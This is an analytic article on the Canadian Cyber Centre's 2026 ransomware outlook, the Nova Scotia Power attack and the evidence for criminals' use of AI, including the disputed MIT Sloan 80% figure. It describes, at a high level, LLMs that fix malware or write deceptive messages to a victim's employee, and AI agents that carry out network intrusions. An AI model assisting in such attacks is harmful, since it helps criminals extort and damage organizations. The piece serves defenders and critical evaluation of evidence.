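# The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's 2026 warning that ransomware criminals use AI

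## Ransomware, the business behind it and the agency that issued the warning

On 28 January 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's authority on cyber security, warned that the ransomware threat in Canada is growing and that criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to get around limited skills and resources. The warning appeared in its *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027* (the Outlook), a public assessment of the two years ahead. The accompanying news release, Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2026), stated more directly that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and harder to detect.

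Ransomware is malicious software that locks files or devices until the victim pays. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) also uses the word for cases in which criminals lock nothing but threaten to publish what they have stolen. Most of the victims in the Outlook are ordinary organizations. One is a health retailer that shut down for days while it rebuilt its systems, and another is a public body that went without some of its services for months.

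### The agency and its sources

The Cyber Centre is the part of the Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) that deals with the public. CSE is the country's foreign signals intelligence agency, which collects electronic communications abroad. The Centre publishes free guidance and advises companies and other levels of government. According to its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, it also leads the federal government's operational response to cyber incidents.

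That position gives it several sources of information. The Centre defends the federal government's own networks, so its staff see attacks on them firsthand. Through CSE's intelligence work, it learns what adversaries are doing at their end. Rajiv Gupta, the Centre's head, says it also receives classified intelligence from foreign partners and insights from private companies. Some victims report attacks too, though many never do.

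The Outlook's footnotes cite its unclassified information, much of it what the Centre calls open-source reporting, and anyone can look it up. Nobody outside government can check the classified information, and the Cyber Centre does not mark which judgements rely on it. It promises only as much justification as it can give while protecting its sources. Readers therefore can't tell whether a judgement with weak public evidence has better classified evidence behind it. The information also stops at 4 September 2025, almost five months before publication, which is a long gap when the subject is AI.

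### An attack, step by step

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware playbook* (2026) divides a ransomware attack into three stages: the criminals get in, they take control, and then they encrypt the data, destroy the backups, usually steal a copy of the data, and demand money. *Protect your organisation against ransomware*, a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes much the same stages but calls them initial access, consolidation and preparation, and impact on target.

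A real case makes a finer division easier to follow. Nova Scotia Power, an electricity company with more than half a million customers, suffered a ransomware attack in the spring of 2025, and the public record is unusually good. The most detailed account is the company's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, which it signed in March 2026 as part of a deal to end a federal privacy investigation.

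Ransomware criminals mostly get into a victim's systems by guessing passwords, exploiting software flaws or phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up a login or opening something harmful. At Nova Scotia Power, on or around 19 March 2025, an employee visited a website that criminals had tampered with and clicked a link in a pop-up. The click installed malware that security researchers call SocGholish or FakeUpdates. That program downloaded more malware, which gave the attackers access.

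**Exploring the network and gaining higher privileges.** The letter has no entry for the next 20 days. From around 8 April, the attackers moved from system to system with domain administrator accounts, which can control most of the computers and users on a company's network. Until 22 April they used further malware to survey the network and collect more logins. The two steps overlapped, although textbooks put exploration before gaining privileges. The company does not explain in the letter how the attackers got the first administrator accounts.

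**Stealing data.** Between 23 and 25 April, the attackers copied files from the company's own network and from its cloud storage. The files held data on about 375,000 current and 540,000 former customers, including bank account and social insurance numbers for some of them. Company officials told a regulator's hearing in August 2026 that the customer records came from a copy made in 2021, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. The company had intended the cloud system to delete such copies within 90 days, but the officials could not say why it never deleted this one.

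**Encrypting.** On 25 April the attackers used the logins they had collected to destroy backups and launch the ransomware. Employees noticed the same day, 37 days after the click on the pop-up, because applications stopped working. In its incident report to the provincial regulator, Nova Scotia Power (2025) listed billing, finance, call-centre and backup systems among those affected, along with several of the tools meant to detect intruders. The power stayed on, but Nova Scotia Power's *Cyber Incident Updates* (2026) explains that the meters, though still measuring, could no longer send in their readings. Customers therefore got estimated bills, which some said were far too high. The company took on 100 people to read meters on foot and finished reconnecting the meters at the end of March 2026.

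**Demanding payment.** The attackers sent a link to an unlisted page on Tor, a network that hides where websites and their visitors are, and proof that they held sensitive customer information. Demands like this usually come with a deadline, after which the criminals may raise the price, destroy the data or leak it.

Many victims then negotiate with the attackers. The Cyber Centre warns that attackers who find a victim's insurance policy on its systems can use the amount of coverage to set the ransom. It also describes an education technology company that paid and was assured that the criminals would delete the data, but they came back and used the same data to demand more money. Nova Scotia Power did not pay. Its chief executive, Peter Gregg, told a committee of the provincial legislature that paying would have been illegal because the company believed the attacker was on a US sanctions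 list. "So we didn't have an option," Gregg said, in a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM.

It is unclear what happened to the stolen data. In its *Timeline of Cyber Incident* (2026), Nova Scotia Power states that it confirmed on 23 May 2025 that the thieves had published stolen data on the dark web, the part of the internet that only special software can reach. But in the compliance letter, ten months later, the company states that no evidence has emerged that "this sensitive data" has become public or been sold. Perhaps the letter refers only to the most sensitive records and the thieves published other data, but neither document has enough detail to tell.

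A smaller disagreement concerns what sort of attack this was. Gregg called it "unprecedented, sophisticated and targeted" and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group based in Russia. The Cyber Centre's general view is that the criminals who attack Canadian organizations are almost certainly opportunistic. The initial break-in looks more opportunistic than targeted, since it depended on an employee happening on the wrong website. The attackers may well have decided to spend several weeks on the company only after they saw whose network they were in.

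No evidence has emerged that the attacker used AI in this case. Neither the compliance letter nor the company's timeline mentions it. That is only weak evidence that AI played no part, since an attacker who asked a chatbot to help with a script might leave nothing for an investigator to find. The company also blacked out most of the technical detail in its December 2025 report. In April 2026 the Nova Scotia Energy Board (2026), the provincial regulator, ordered it to restore the details that the compliance letter had since made public. The case is still a useful baseline for what follows, because the attacker took the records of some 900,000 people using a pop-up and some administrator logins over five weeks, and nothing in the published sequence of events needs AI to explain it.

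### Who does what

One criminal does not have to be good at all of these steps. For years, criminals have been able to buy working encryption software or access to victims' systems from other criminals.

The best-known arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS). A core group of developers writes the ransomware and sells or leases it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The developers may charge up front, take a subscription, keep a share of each ransom or combine these. Alongside them work the initial access brokers, who break into company networks and then sell the entry to someone else. An affiliate who buys from a broker can skip the first step entirely. In terms of the Nova Scotia Power timeline, a broker could have supplied the events of 19 March and a developer the software of 25 April, leaving an affiliate with the weeks in between. (Whether anyone divided the work that way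 in this case is not public.)

The Cyber Centre traces the first reported ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS) to 2012 and a program called Reveton, which displayed a fake police notice on the victim's screen and threatened jail unless the victim paid with a prepaid card. Reveton's operators sold the program to other criminals, and the number of victims rose. The Centre judges that the core members of the groups that matter most to Canada today are most likely Russian speakers working from former Soviet states, while their affiliates can be anywhere.

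The Cyber Centre judges it very likely that ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS) has lowered the technical barriers to entry, meaning that people who could not have built the tools themselves can now carry out ransomware attacks. The Centre expects AI to have the same effect. But RaaS had been reducing the skill an attacker needs for about a decade before criminals had capable chatbots, so a rise in the number of unskilled attackers would not by itself be strong evidence of AI's effect.

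### From locked files to stolen ones

In the early years, the criminals' only leverage was the locked files, so a victim with good backups could restore everything and ignore them. That changed in 2019, when an American security company missed a payment deadline set by a group called Maze, and Maze published about 700 megabytes of the company's data on its own website. This was the first known case of double extortion, in which criminals steal files before encrypting them so that they can also threaten to publish them. Backups don't protect a victim against publication. Some groups have since added pressure by flooding a victim's website with traffic until it fails, or by demanding money from the victim's customers and suppliers.

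Most recently, some ransomware groups have begun to rely on stolen data alone, without encrypting their victims' files. Hunters International moved most of its effort to these exfiltration-only attacks, and in January 2025 it very likely renamed itself World Leaks. The group gives its affiliates a purpose-built tool for copying data out of a network. Exfiltration-only attacks appeal to criminals because they are quicker and simpler to carry out, according to open-source reporting that the Cyber Centre cites. The Centre calls the trend a notable shift but expects most groups to keep encrypting.

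The shift toward stealing data without encrypting it can make intrusions harder to notice. Nova Scotia Power discovered its intruders because the encryption broke its applications. If they had only copied the data and left, the first sign of trouble might have been the ransom demand. The shift also makes ransomware harder to count, because an agency that includes theft without encryption will find more cases than one that looks only for locked systems.

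The three groups that the Cyber Centre ranks as the top ransomware threats to Canada in 2024 all practise double extortion. The Centre does not say how many attacks the ranking is based on.

- **Akira** appeared in April 2023 and works as a RaaS group, with victims in manufacturing and telecommunications. The Centre thinks it very likely has links to Conti, a large group that has since disbanded. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, hosts an advisory that puts Akira's proceeds at about 244 million US dollars by late September 2025.
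- **Play** began in June 2022 as a closed group that did its own attacks, then opened up to affiliates in November 2023. Its victims include technology and professional services firms.
- **Medusa**, the oldest of the three, dates from June 2021. It also runs on the RaaS model and has hit critical infrastructure, the services such as power and health care that a society cannot easily do without.

Play and Medusa were both operating before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they did not need AI to get started, though they may use it now. The Centre's short profiles of the three groups do not mention AI.

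### Language models and agents

Most of what the Cyber Centre says about criminals and AI concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. A trained LLM can write, translate, summarize and produce computer code on request. On its own, an LLM only produces output, so a person has to send the email or run the code it writes.

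An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer. A person gives it a goal. The agent takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step based on it, and it can continue for a long time without further instructions. Programmers use agents every day for ordinary software work.

A hypothetical version of the Nova Scotia Power attack, in which the attackers used AI, illustrates the difference. An LLM might have helped them polish the wording of the pop-up or sort the stolen files to find the most damaging ones, but they would still have had to explore the network themselves. A capable agent might also have done that exploring for them, which took the two weeks between 8 and 22 April.

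The Cyber Centre writes in its playbook that an AI agent can find weak points, get past defences, deploy malware and erase the traces in one continuous run, and can do in minutes what once took days or weeks. It adds that defenders could use their own agents to cut an infected computer off from the network within seconds. The Centre gives no example in this passage of a ransomware attack in which an agent did all this.

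## What the report says about AI, how sure it is and what it cites

The Outlook's section on AI is shorter and more cautious than that passage of the playbook. It has three sentences, about 80 words in a 26-page document, and does not mention agents.

It opens with a forecast. As AI improves and spreads through Canadian organizations, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes, "some cybercriminals will almost certainly adopt AI capabilities" to target victims and lower the technical barriers to entry. Next comes a statement about what is already happening: criminals have been using generative AI, and large language models in particular, at various stages of ransomware attacks. The Centre lists five uses:

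- developing malware
- generating deepfakes, which are faked images, audio or video
- automating negotiations with victims
- researching vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system
- social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access

According to the Centre, using AI helps reduce the limits of skill and resources that cybercriminals typically face.

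The Centre predicts that some criminals will adopt AI, then oddly reports one sentence later that they have already been using it for malware, deepfakes and other purposes. It may have meant that more criminals will adopt AI, or that criminals will find more uses for it, but it doesn't say so. It is also unclear why the spread of AI through Canadian organizations should matter, since criminals can use chatbots whether or not their victims do. The Centre may have thought that AI systems inside a company give attackers something new to attack, but it doesn't discuss this.

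The Centre says it uses "we assess" or "we judge" to mark an analytic judgement, and words such as "likely" to express how probable that judgement is. The forecast uses both. The list of uses and the claim about skill and resources use neither, so the Centre is presenting them as plain fact. Readers can reasonably ask for their source, and the only public one is a single endnote.

### How sure is "almost certainly"?

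The Cyber Centre attaches a range of percentages to each of its probability words.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 9% |
| Very unlikely / very improbable | 10 to 24% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 25 to 39% |
| Roughly even chance | 40 to 59% |
| Likely / probably | 60 to 74% |
| Very likely / very probable | 75 to 89% |
| Almost certainly | 90 to 99% |

These numbers look more exact than they are. The Centre says it based them on logic, the available information, earlier judgements and "methods that increase the accuracy of estimates", which it does not name, and not on statistical analysis. So "almost certainly" records how confident the analysts were, not a finding that criminals took up the new technology in at least 90 of 100 similar situations.

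The Outlook's percentages aren't based on counts of past cases, which is acceptable because nobody has a hundred similar situations to count. But one forecast can't show whether the percentages are accurate. Testing them would require collecting many judgements that the Centre rated "almost certainly" and checking whether at least nine in ten came true. The Outlook doesn't include a record of how the Centre's past forecasts turned out.

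The AI forecast would be an easy success in any record of forecast accuracy. It would be false only if almost no cybercriminals anywhere used a cheap and widely available tool for two years. The Centre doesn't specify how many criminals or what share of attacks the forecast covers, and the criminals don't have to attack anyone in Canada. One of the Centre's own sources shows that at least one ransomware group had already done what the forecast describes by 2024.

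The forecast mentions barriers to entry, but the Centre does not make clear whether it means that criminals will adopt AI *in order to* lower them or that their use of AI *will in fact* lower them. The first reading concerns only criminals' intentions, and the intention would be strange, since established criminals gain little from new competitors. On the second reading, the forecast would be substantial, and a researcher could test it by looking for newcomers who would have failed without AI.

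Its judgement about victims has a similar problem. The Centre writes that all organizations and individuals in Canada "almost certainly risk being targeted by ransomware at some point". Risking something already means having some chance of it, so the sentence literally means there is a 90 to 99% probability that they all have some chance of being targeted. Someone reading quickly might think that nearly everyone in Canada will be attacked, which the Centre did not write. Disproving the judgement would require finding an organization with no chance of ever being a target. A company that closed after 50 years without an incident would not disprove it, because the company was at risk the whole time.

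The Outlook makes the same point twice more. It states in the executive summary that all organizations "are at risk", with no probability word. In a later passage for people who think their company is too small to interest a criminal, it states that any organization "can likely be susceptible", which would mean a probability of only 60 to 74% on the Centre's scale. The analysts probably didn't intend three different levels of confidence.

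The judgement in this public warning is meant to persuade small-business owners to back up their files, so it hardly matters whether anyone could refute it. But in that case, the probability word only makes the judgement sound more precise.

The Centre makes forecasts that could turn out wrong. It judges that most ransomware groups will "likely" go on encrypting files, and if most have stopped by 2027, that will count against the forecast. The forecast could well fail, since the same paragraph cites an Infosecurity Magazine article whose headline reports that only a fifth of ransomware attacks now encrypt data.

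Vague forecasts also make the ratings hard to compare. The Centre rates it only "very likely" that RaaS has lowered the technical barriers, although criminals have been renting out ransomware since 2012. It gives the higher rating, "almost certainly", to its AI forecast, which is about something that had barely begun. The higher rating makes sense because so little has to happen for the AI forecast to come true, but a reader who compares only the two labels would conclude that the Centre is surer about AI than about RaaS.

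### What had changed since 2024, and what changed afterwards

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had already written in its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, which uses information up to 20 September 2024, that AI technologies "are almost certainly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious activity online. That judgement is in the present tense, while the Outlook, a year later, uses the future tense. The Centre had not necessarily changed its mind, because the earlier judgement covered everything from phishing to foreign states' spying and the later one is about ransomware.

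The link between AI and ransomware was new. The 2024 assessment has a long section on ransomware that does not mention AI. It discusses AI elsewhere, in connection with phishing emails, deepfakes, disinformation and the sifting of bulk data by foreign intelligence services. Two of the Outlook's five uses, deepfakes and social engineering, had therefore already appeared there. The other three, malware development, automated negotiation and vulnerability research, had no direct counterpart in the earlier section on AI. The closest was a forecast that technically skilled attackers would try to automate parts of an attack, whereas in the Outlook the Centre's concern has moved to people with less skill.

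In 2024 the Centre thought that RaaS was "almost certainly" contributing to the rise in ransomware incidents by lowering the barriers. The Outlook makes the weaker claim that RaaS has lowered the barriers, but gives it a lower rating, "very likely". The Centre does not explain the difference, which may only reflect a change of author.

The Outlook's cut-off date was 4 September 2025, almost five months before newspapers reported the warning. They understandably presented it as a description of that week. The public evidence cited in the AI passage is older still, consisting of three web pages from January to March 2025.

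In a June statement on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) wrote that these models can help attackers find and exploit flaws much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have from days or weeks to hours. The Centre also wrote that the Outlook had assessed that AI "is also lowering barriers to entry", although the Outlook had presented this as a forecast.

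The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published in late October, covers AI agents, which are accelerating cyberattacks according to its subtitle. The Centre's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) followed on 21 November and warns that attackers increasingly use such tools to find and attack systems connected to the internet. Both are better starting points than the Outlook for the Centre's current view.

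### The sources in endnote 16

The PDF edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2025), gives the full text of endnote 16, the only note in the AI section. The note follows the sentence on skill and resources, but the Centre presumably meant it to cover the five uses too, since they have no note of their own. It lists three web pages from early 2025, all by companies that sell protection against cyberattacks. These companies benefit when people are worried, but they also investigate many attacks, so their interest is a reason to examine their observations closely rather than ignore them.

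One of the pages, CrowdStrike's *How do AI-powered cyberattacks work?*, is a general explainer that the American security company has revised since the Cyber Centre cited it. The current version reports no actual ransomware attacks. It has a short paragraph saying that AI can be used in ransomware attacks to research targets, identify vulnerabilities, alter the malicious files so that they are harder to spot, or encrypt data. (Encryption is a puzzling example, because encrypting files is a routine computation that needs no AI.) The paragraph names no group or victim. Elsewhere, the page does describe real cases, including a payment fraud in which criminals staged a video meeting with deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer and other staff, and an employee transferred 25.6 million US dollars.

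The leaked chats of Black Basta are much better evidence. The Cyber Centre had listed Black Basta, a RaaS group, among the top five ransomware threats worldwide in 2023. In February 2025 someone posted more than 200,000 of the group's internal messages on Telegram, written between September 2023 and September 2024. The leaker claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* found no sign of such attacks in the messages and could not identify the leaker.

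Many of the messages are about routine office matters, including the weekly canteen menu. The members wrote them for each other, so they had little reason to exaggerate what they did with AI. Health-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025), a separate analysis of the leak for the health sector, also lists ChatGPT among the tools that members often mentioned.

The remaining page is about FunkSec, a group that appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) infers the group's use of AI largely from the comments in its code, which programmers write to explain what each part does. The comments were in perfect English, while the group's members wrote very basic English elsewhere. FunkSec also credited AI in its own posts and released a chatbot for criminal use.

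None of this is proof, because comments can come from copied code, and the researchers think the group making the claims mainly wanted attention. Check Point Research hedges its conclusion with "likely" and "appear", which seems appropriate.

The Black Basta and FunkSec cases both support the claim that criminals use AI to develop malware. A Black Basta developer asked ChatGPT to help fix an error in a tool, and the group's leader told another programmer to use ChatGPT to translate malware into a different programming language, though Trellix does not show the result. FunkSec's author probably had AI help with the ransomware itself.

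The chats also show a Black Basta member using ChatGPT for social engineering. The member logged into a computer at a victim company while an employee was using it, and the employee noticed. The member quickly had ChatGPT write a message saying that a professional check of the network was under way and that there was nothing to worry about. This was a minor use of AI, but it may have kept the attack going, and a chatbot can help someone who does not write English well with this kind of task.

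The report has little support for what it says about deepfakes. In October 2024 a FunkSec member posted a recording of a supposed phone call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, which Check Point Research found was clearly AI-generated. The group used it to advertise itself, not to break into anything or extort money.

The only support for the use of AI in vulnerability research is CrowdStrike's statement that AI can do it. Neither Trellix nor Check Point Research describes anyone using AI to look for flaws. According to Health-ISAC, Black Basta appeared to favour flaws that were already public and had readily available attack code, so it may have needed little research of its own.

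No page cited in the endnote contains an example of automated negotiation. A Black Basta negotiator did tell the group's leader that ChatGPT was now automating the collection of contact details at victim companies, which the group wanted for emails and phone calls. An analyst at the Cyber Centre may have read that as automated negotiation, or the item may have come from another source.

### Does the endnote support the claim about skill?

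The Centre attached the note to the sentence on skill and resources, and the two groups differ on this.

Black Basta apparently had two offices in Moscow, its own programmers, and separate teams for phoning, negotiating and sending spam. AI may well have saved its members time, but they still needed talented people. In April 2024 the leader remarked that replacing one piece of malware had taken a year because the new programmer was not as good as the old one. The new programmer appears to be the person who asked ChatGPT for help with a faulty tool. Trellix concluded that the group worked much as Conti, the gang it descended from, had.

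FunkSec fits the claim far better. Check Point Research judged the ransomware's developer to be inexperienced, and one of the group's promoters asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Yet new versions came out only days apart, and AI is a plausible explanation for that speed.

FunkSec recycled many of its supposed leaks from earlier campaigns by hacktivists, people who hack for political causes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, named several kinds of company that the group listed as victims and noted that none had publicly confirmed an attack. The group's ransomware was also clumsy. Check Point Research found that the program called its main encryption routine from five places, while ordinary ransomware would call it once.

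A later account, published in *Decrypted* on 29 July 2025, was available to the Cyber Centre five weeks before the Outlook's cut-off. In it, Zezula (2025), a malware researcher at the company that owns the antivirus maker Avast, announced a free tool for unlocking files FunkSec had encrypted. Zezula described the ransomware as dead and wrote that samples of it "mostly fail to work". The group had listed 113 victims in all, the last on 15 March 2025.

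Zezula's timeline also suggests that the AI-assisted ransomware doesn't explain most of the 85 victims that made FunkSec known in December 2024. The first victims appeared on the group's website on 4 December, but the first known sample of the finished ransomware dates from 31 December. Zezula therefore assumes that the group began by stealing data and added encryption later.

FunkSec said AI accounted for about 20% of its operations, which nobody outside the group can check. In The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware*, Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo points to the contrast between the group's polished messages and its sloppy malware, which helped analysts take the malware apart. He expects AI to speed up cybercrime but also to leave typical mistakes in the code that defenders can learn to recognize.

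FunkSec's program must have locked some victims' files, because Avast had been working with police to help recover them. AI probably helped a beginner enter the ransomware business for a little over three months, with poor results. That lowers the barrier to entry in a limited sense, and a more skilled beginner or a better model might have done much more damage. But the Centre cited only the January account, written when the group was best known, and did not mention what happened to the group afterward.

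### Could classified evidence fill the gaps?

The Cyber Centre could reply that its analysts also read classified reporting, which they can't cite in an endnote. An agency that intercepts foreign communications might well have seen a gang use a chatbot to conduct its negotiations.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's use of classified sources is a good reason not to call the unsupported items false, but a weaker reason to believe them. The Centre says it relies on classified and unclassified sources for its key judgements, and only one of those mentions AI. That judgement is very general: ransomware criminals "will very likely continue" to use advances in areas like AI and cryptocurrency while developing new ways to extort money. The five uses of AI that the report lists are not among the key judgements. The Centre could have said that its own reporting supports the list without revealing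 anything about its sources, but it did not.

The forecast predicts only that "some" criminals will adopt AI, which is also a faint hint that the agency lacks strong secret evidence of ransomware groups using it widely. With such evidence, the agency would have little reason to make so weak a prediction. But analysts sometimes write vaguely to protect secrets.

The public evidence on malware and social engineering is good enough without the Centre's word, but the Outlook offers no other support for its claim about automated negotiation. That claim still deserves some credence, because the Centre sees things that outsiders do not and has no evident reason to make up such a detail. Anyone who repeats it should cite the Centre, not the three companies.

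### How the press reported it

Most people who heard of the warning heard of it through the news, which dropped most of the hedges. The Canadian Press story, which ran as CFJC Today's *Criminals using AI to commit ransomware attacks, cybersecurity centre warns* (2026), stayed closest to the text. It reports that criminals now use AI to look for security flaws, write malware, make deepfakes and automate negotiations. It also states as fact that AI helps criminals overcome technical barriers and a lack of resources, leaving out the qualifier "Some cybercriminals will almost certainly". Of the five uses in the warning, the story omits only social engineering, which is one of the two with good public evidence.

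Other outlets went further. Digital Watch's *Canada’s Cyber Centre flags rising ransomware risks for 2025 to 2027* has attacks becoming "faster, cheaper and harder to detect" and intensifying through 2027, "driven by AI" among other things. Global News' *Ransomware is a ‘significant’ threat in Canada* quotes nearly the same words, "cheaper and faster to conduct and harder to detect", as a finding of the report. (Global News also gives 200 million dollars as the earlier total for recovery costs, when in the Outlook that is the amount by which the costs rose between 2019 and 2021.)

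That phrase comes from the news release, where Communications Security Establishment Canada used it without a probability word or a source. It does not appear in the web edition or the PDF of the Outlook, and the Centre does not name AI there as a cause of the rise in attacks. In the release, the phrase directly follows a sentence that begins "The Cyber Centre assesses", so a reporter could easily have taken it for part of the assessment.

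Among the Centre's published sources, CrowdStrike's explainer is the closest match to what the report says about AI. The current version says AI makes attacks easier and faster to carry out and often harder to detect, and it recommends CrowdStrike's own AI-based security platform.

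## What counts as a ransomware attack that uses AI

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's Outlook does not define what counts as using AI in a ransomware attack or estimate how often criminals do it. A working paper from MIT's business school put the share of ransomware attacks that are AI-driven at about 80%, and two security companies got 65% and 84% from surveys of victims. The three numbers measure different things, and none shows how many attacks would have failed without AI.

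### Three degrees of AI use

In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI for some tasks but carry out or direct every step themselves. Examples include the Black Basta member who had ChatGPT write a reassuring message to a suspicious employee, and a programmer who asks a chatbot to repair a script and then runs it by hand. Most of the five uses on the Cyber Centre's list fit this category, although automated negotiation would go beyond it if nobody read the messages before they went out.

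Some malware requests text or code from a language model while it runs, whereas ordinary malware arrives with all its instructions inside it. It acts on what the model returns, so it may behave differently on each computer it reaches. PromptLock is the best-known example, though it came from a university, not criminals.

In an agent-run attack, a person sets the goal, and an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the technical steps, as in the JADEPUFFER case. This differs from malware that consults a model, because the malware's author plans in advance when the program will query the model, whereas an agent makes its own plans.

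The word "most" leaves room for argument. In *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026), Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, described an attack in which some parts appeared to be the work of a human operator at the keyboard and others the work of an AI agent. Bitdefender had not investigated such a hybrid before. Whether it counts as AI-assisted or agent-run depends on how much of the work the agent did and how closely the person directed it. A careful count would probably put such cases in a separate category.

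These degrees describe how much AI did, but AI made a difference only if the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without it. An agent might run an entire attack against a company whose passwords were so weak that any beginner could have got in. But a single chatbot message like Black Basta's might be the only reason an employee didn't call the IT department, though nobody can rerun the attack without that message to find out.

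Asking whether AI was decisive in each attack can miss its effect on the total number of attacks. If AI saves an attacker a week but leaves the victim no worse off than without it, AI was not decisive in that attack. However, the attacker can use that week to attack someone else.

### Some hard cases

A workable rule is to count an attack if someone used AI for a task in that attack, or to make a tool that did part of the breaking in, stealing or encrypting. Four difficult cases test this rule.

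**A negotiator translates messages to the victim with a chatbot.** This is an AI-assisted attack because extortion is part of the attack. AI probably wasn't decisive, because the criminals had already stolen or locked the files. A count of such attacks should specify what kind of AI it covers. Online translation services used neural networks years before ChatGPT, so a definition that covered all AI would include any criminal who pasted a ransom note into one of them. The Cyber Centre's list avoids this problem because it is about generative AI.

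If a group once used AI to build its website, its later attacks do not count under the rule. This is slightly uncomfortable, because the group may threaten to publish every victim's data on that site. Malware that a group wrote once with AI's help does count each time the group uses it, because the malware does the technical work of the attack, whereas the group could have made its website from any ready-made template. Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, as long as they said where.

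An attack counts if the affiliate buys an entry point that a broker found with AI, even if the affiliate has never used a chatbot and doesn't know how the broker found it. AI may well have been decisive in such an attack, but a researcher who asked only whether the ransomware group uses AI would miss its role.

If an employee falls for a well-written phishing email and nobody knows whether a person or AI wrote it, the use of AI should be recorded as "unknown". Good grammar doesn't prove that AI was used. Fluent criminals wrote convincing emails long before chatbots existed, and others copied real ones from banks and delivery companies. Any accurate count needs a separate category for these unknown cases, which would probably be the largest.

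### One hundred attacks and three percentages

Suppose five groups carry out 100 ransomware attacks in a year. Four of the groups have used a chatbot at least once, for any purpose, and those four carry out 80 of the attacks. AI plays some part in 20 of the 100 attacks. Without AI, 6 of those 20 would have failed or done less damage.

The share of the attacks that used AI depends on how the researcher counts them. It is 80% if every attack by a group that has ever used AI counts, 20% if only attacks in which AI was used count, and 6% if only attacks in which AI was decisive count. All three figures are correct, and a newspaper could describe any of them as the share of attacks "powered by AI".

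Counting by group is the easiest method, because it requires only one fact about each group and none about individual attacks, but it produces the strangest results. Suppose the largest of the four groups carried out 50 of the attacks, and its only use of AI was one member asking a chatbot to translate a web page. That one request would raise the total from 30% to 80%. The share can also only rise, since a group that has used a chatbot once stays in the count. Chatbots are now so common that the share would soon approach 100%, whatever criminals used them for.

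### The 80% figure from MIT Sloan

The best-known figure for ransomware attacks that use AI is based on which group carried out each attack. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, dated 10 April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues examined 2,811 recorded ransomware incidents and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "threat actors utilizing AI". Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

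The paper gives no criteria for classifying a group as using AI. It lists eight groups that qualified, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. A later table gives yearly figures for ten groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. So the 80.83% is apparently the share of the ten groups' attacks that those eight carried out, not a share of all ransomware attacks or even of a broad sample of them.

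| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Source the paper gives when counting the group as an AI user |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | Not counted |
| Akira | 314 | Web page about AI-driven attacks expected in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted |
| Black Basta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
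| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point Research's study of the group |
| **Total** | **2,811** | |

The 80.83% figure excludes Play and Medusa, but both appear in a table headed as a list of the top ten "AI associated" ransomware groups. If that heading were right, all 2,811 incidents would count and the figure would be 100%.

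There are other signs of haste. Siegel and colleagues swap the totals for ALPHV and Black Basta from one page to another, though this doesn't change the sum. They record 34 FunkSec attacks in 2023, but the group's first known victims date from December 2024. For Akira, they cite a web page whose title warns of AI-driven attacks to come in 2025, which isn't evidence that AI played a part in 314 attacks in 2024.

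The paper also treats ordinary automation as AI. It lists WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread by themselves across networks worldwide in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. It classes LockBit's software as using AI because the software switches off antivirus programs and tends to start encrypting at night or on weekends. A programmer can do both without AI, using a few fixed instructions and the computer's clock.

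Two well-known security researchers publicly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said the claim was also untrue. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak, wrote on LinkedIn that the authors seemed to count any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how they knew. He added that several of the groups had died out before 2023.

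The strongest of these objections is that evidence is missing, which anyone can confirm from the footnotes. The objection about defunct groups is fair but weakens the percentage less, because it applies to groups such as Maze and REvil, which Siegel and colleagues use as examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do. All eight groups in the count have incidents recorded for 2024. The critics' claim that many of these groups did not use AI is also hard for outsiders to confirm. At least one of the eight did, since Black Basta's leaked chats show members using ChatGPT. Siegel and colleagues could have cited the leak, which came out two months before their paper, but they cited a general advisory for Black Basta instead.

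Good public evidence of AI use exists for only two groups on the list, Black Basta and FunkSec. Counting only those two would lower the share from 81% to about 9%. Even the lower figure would not show how many of their attacks involved AI.

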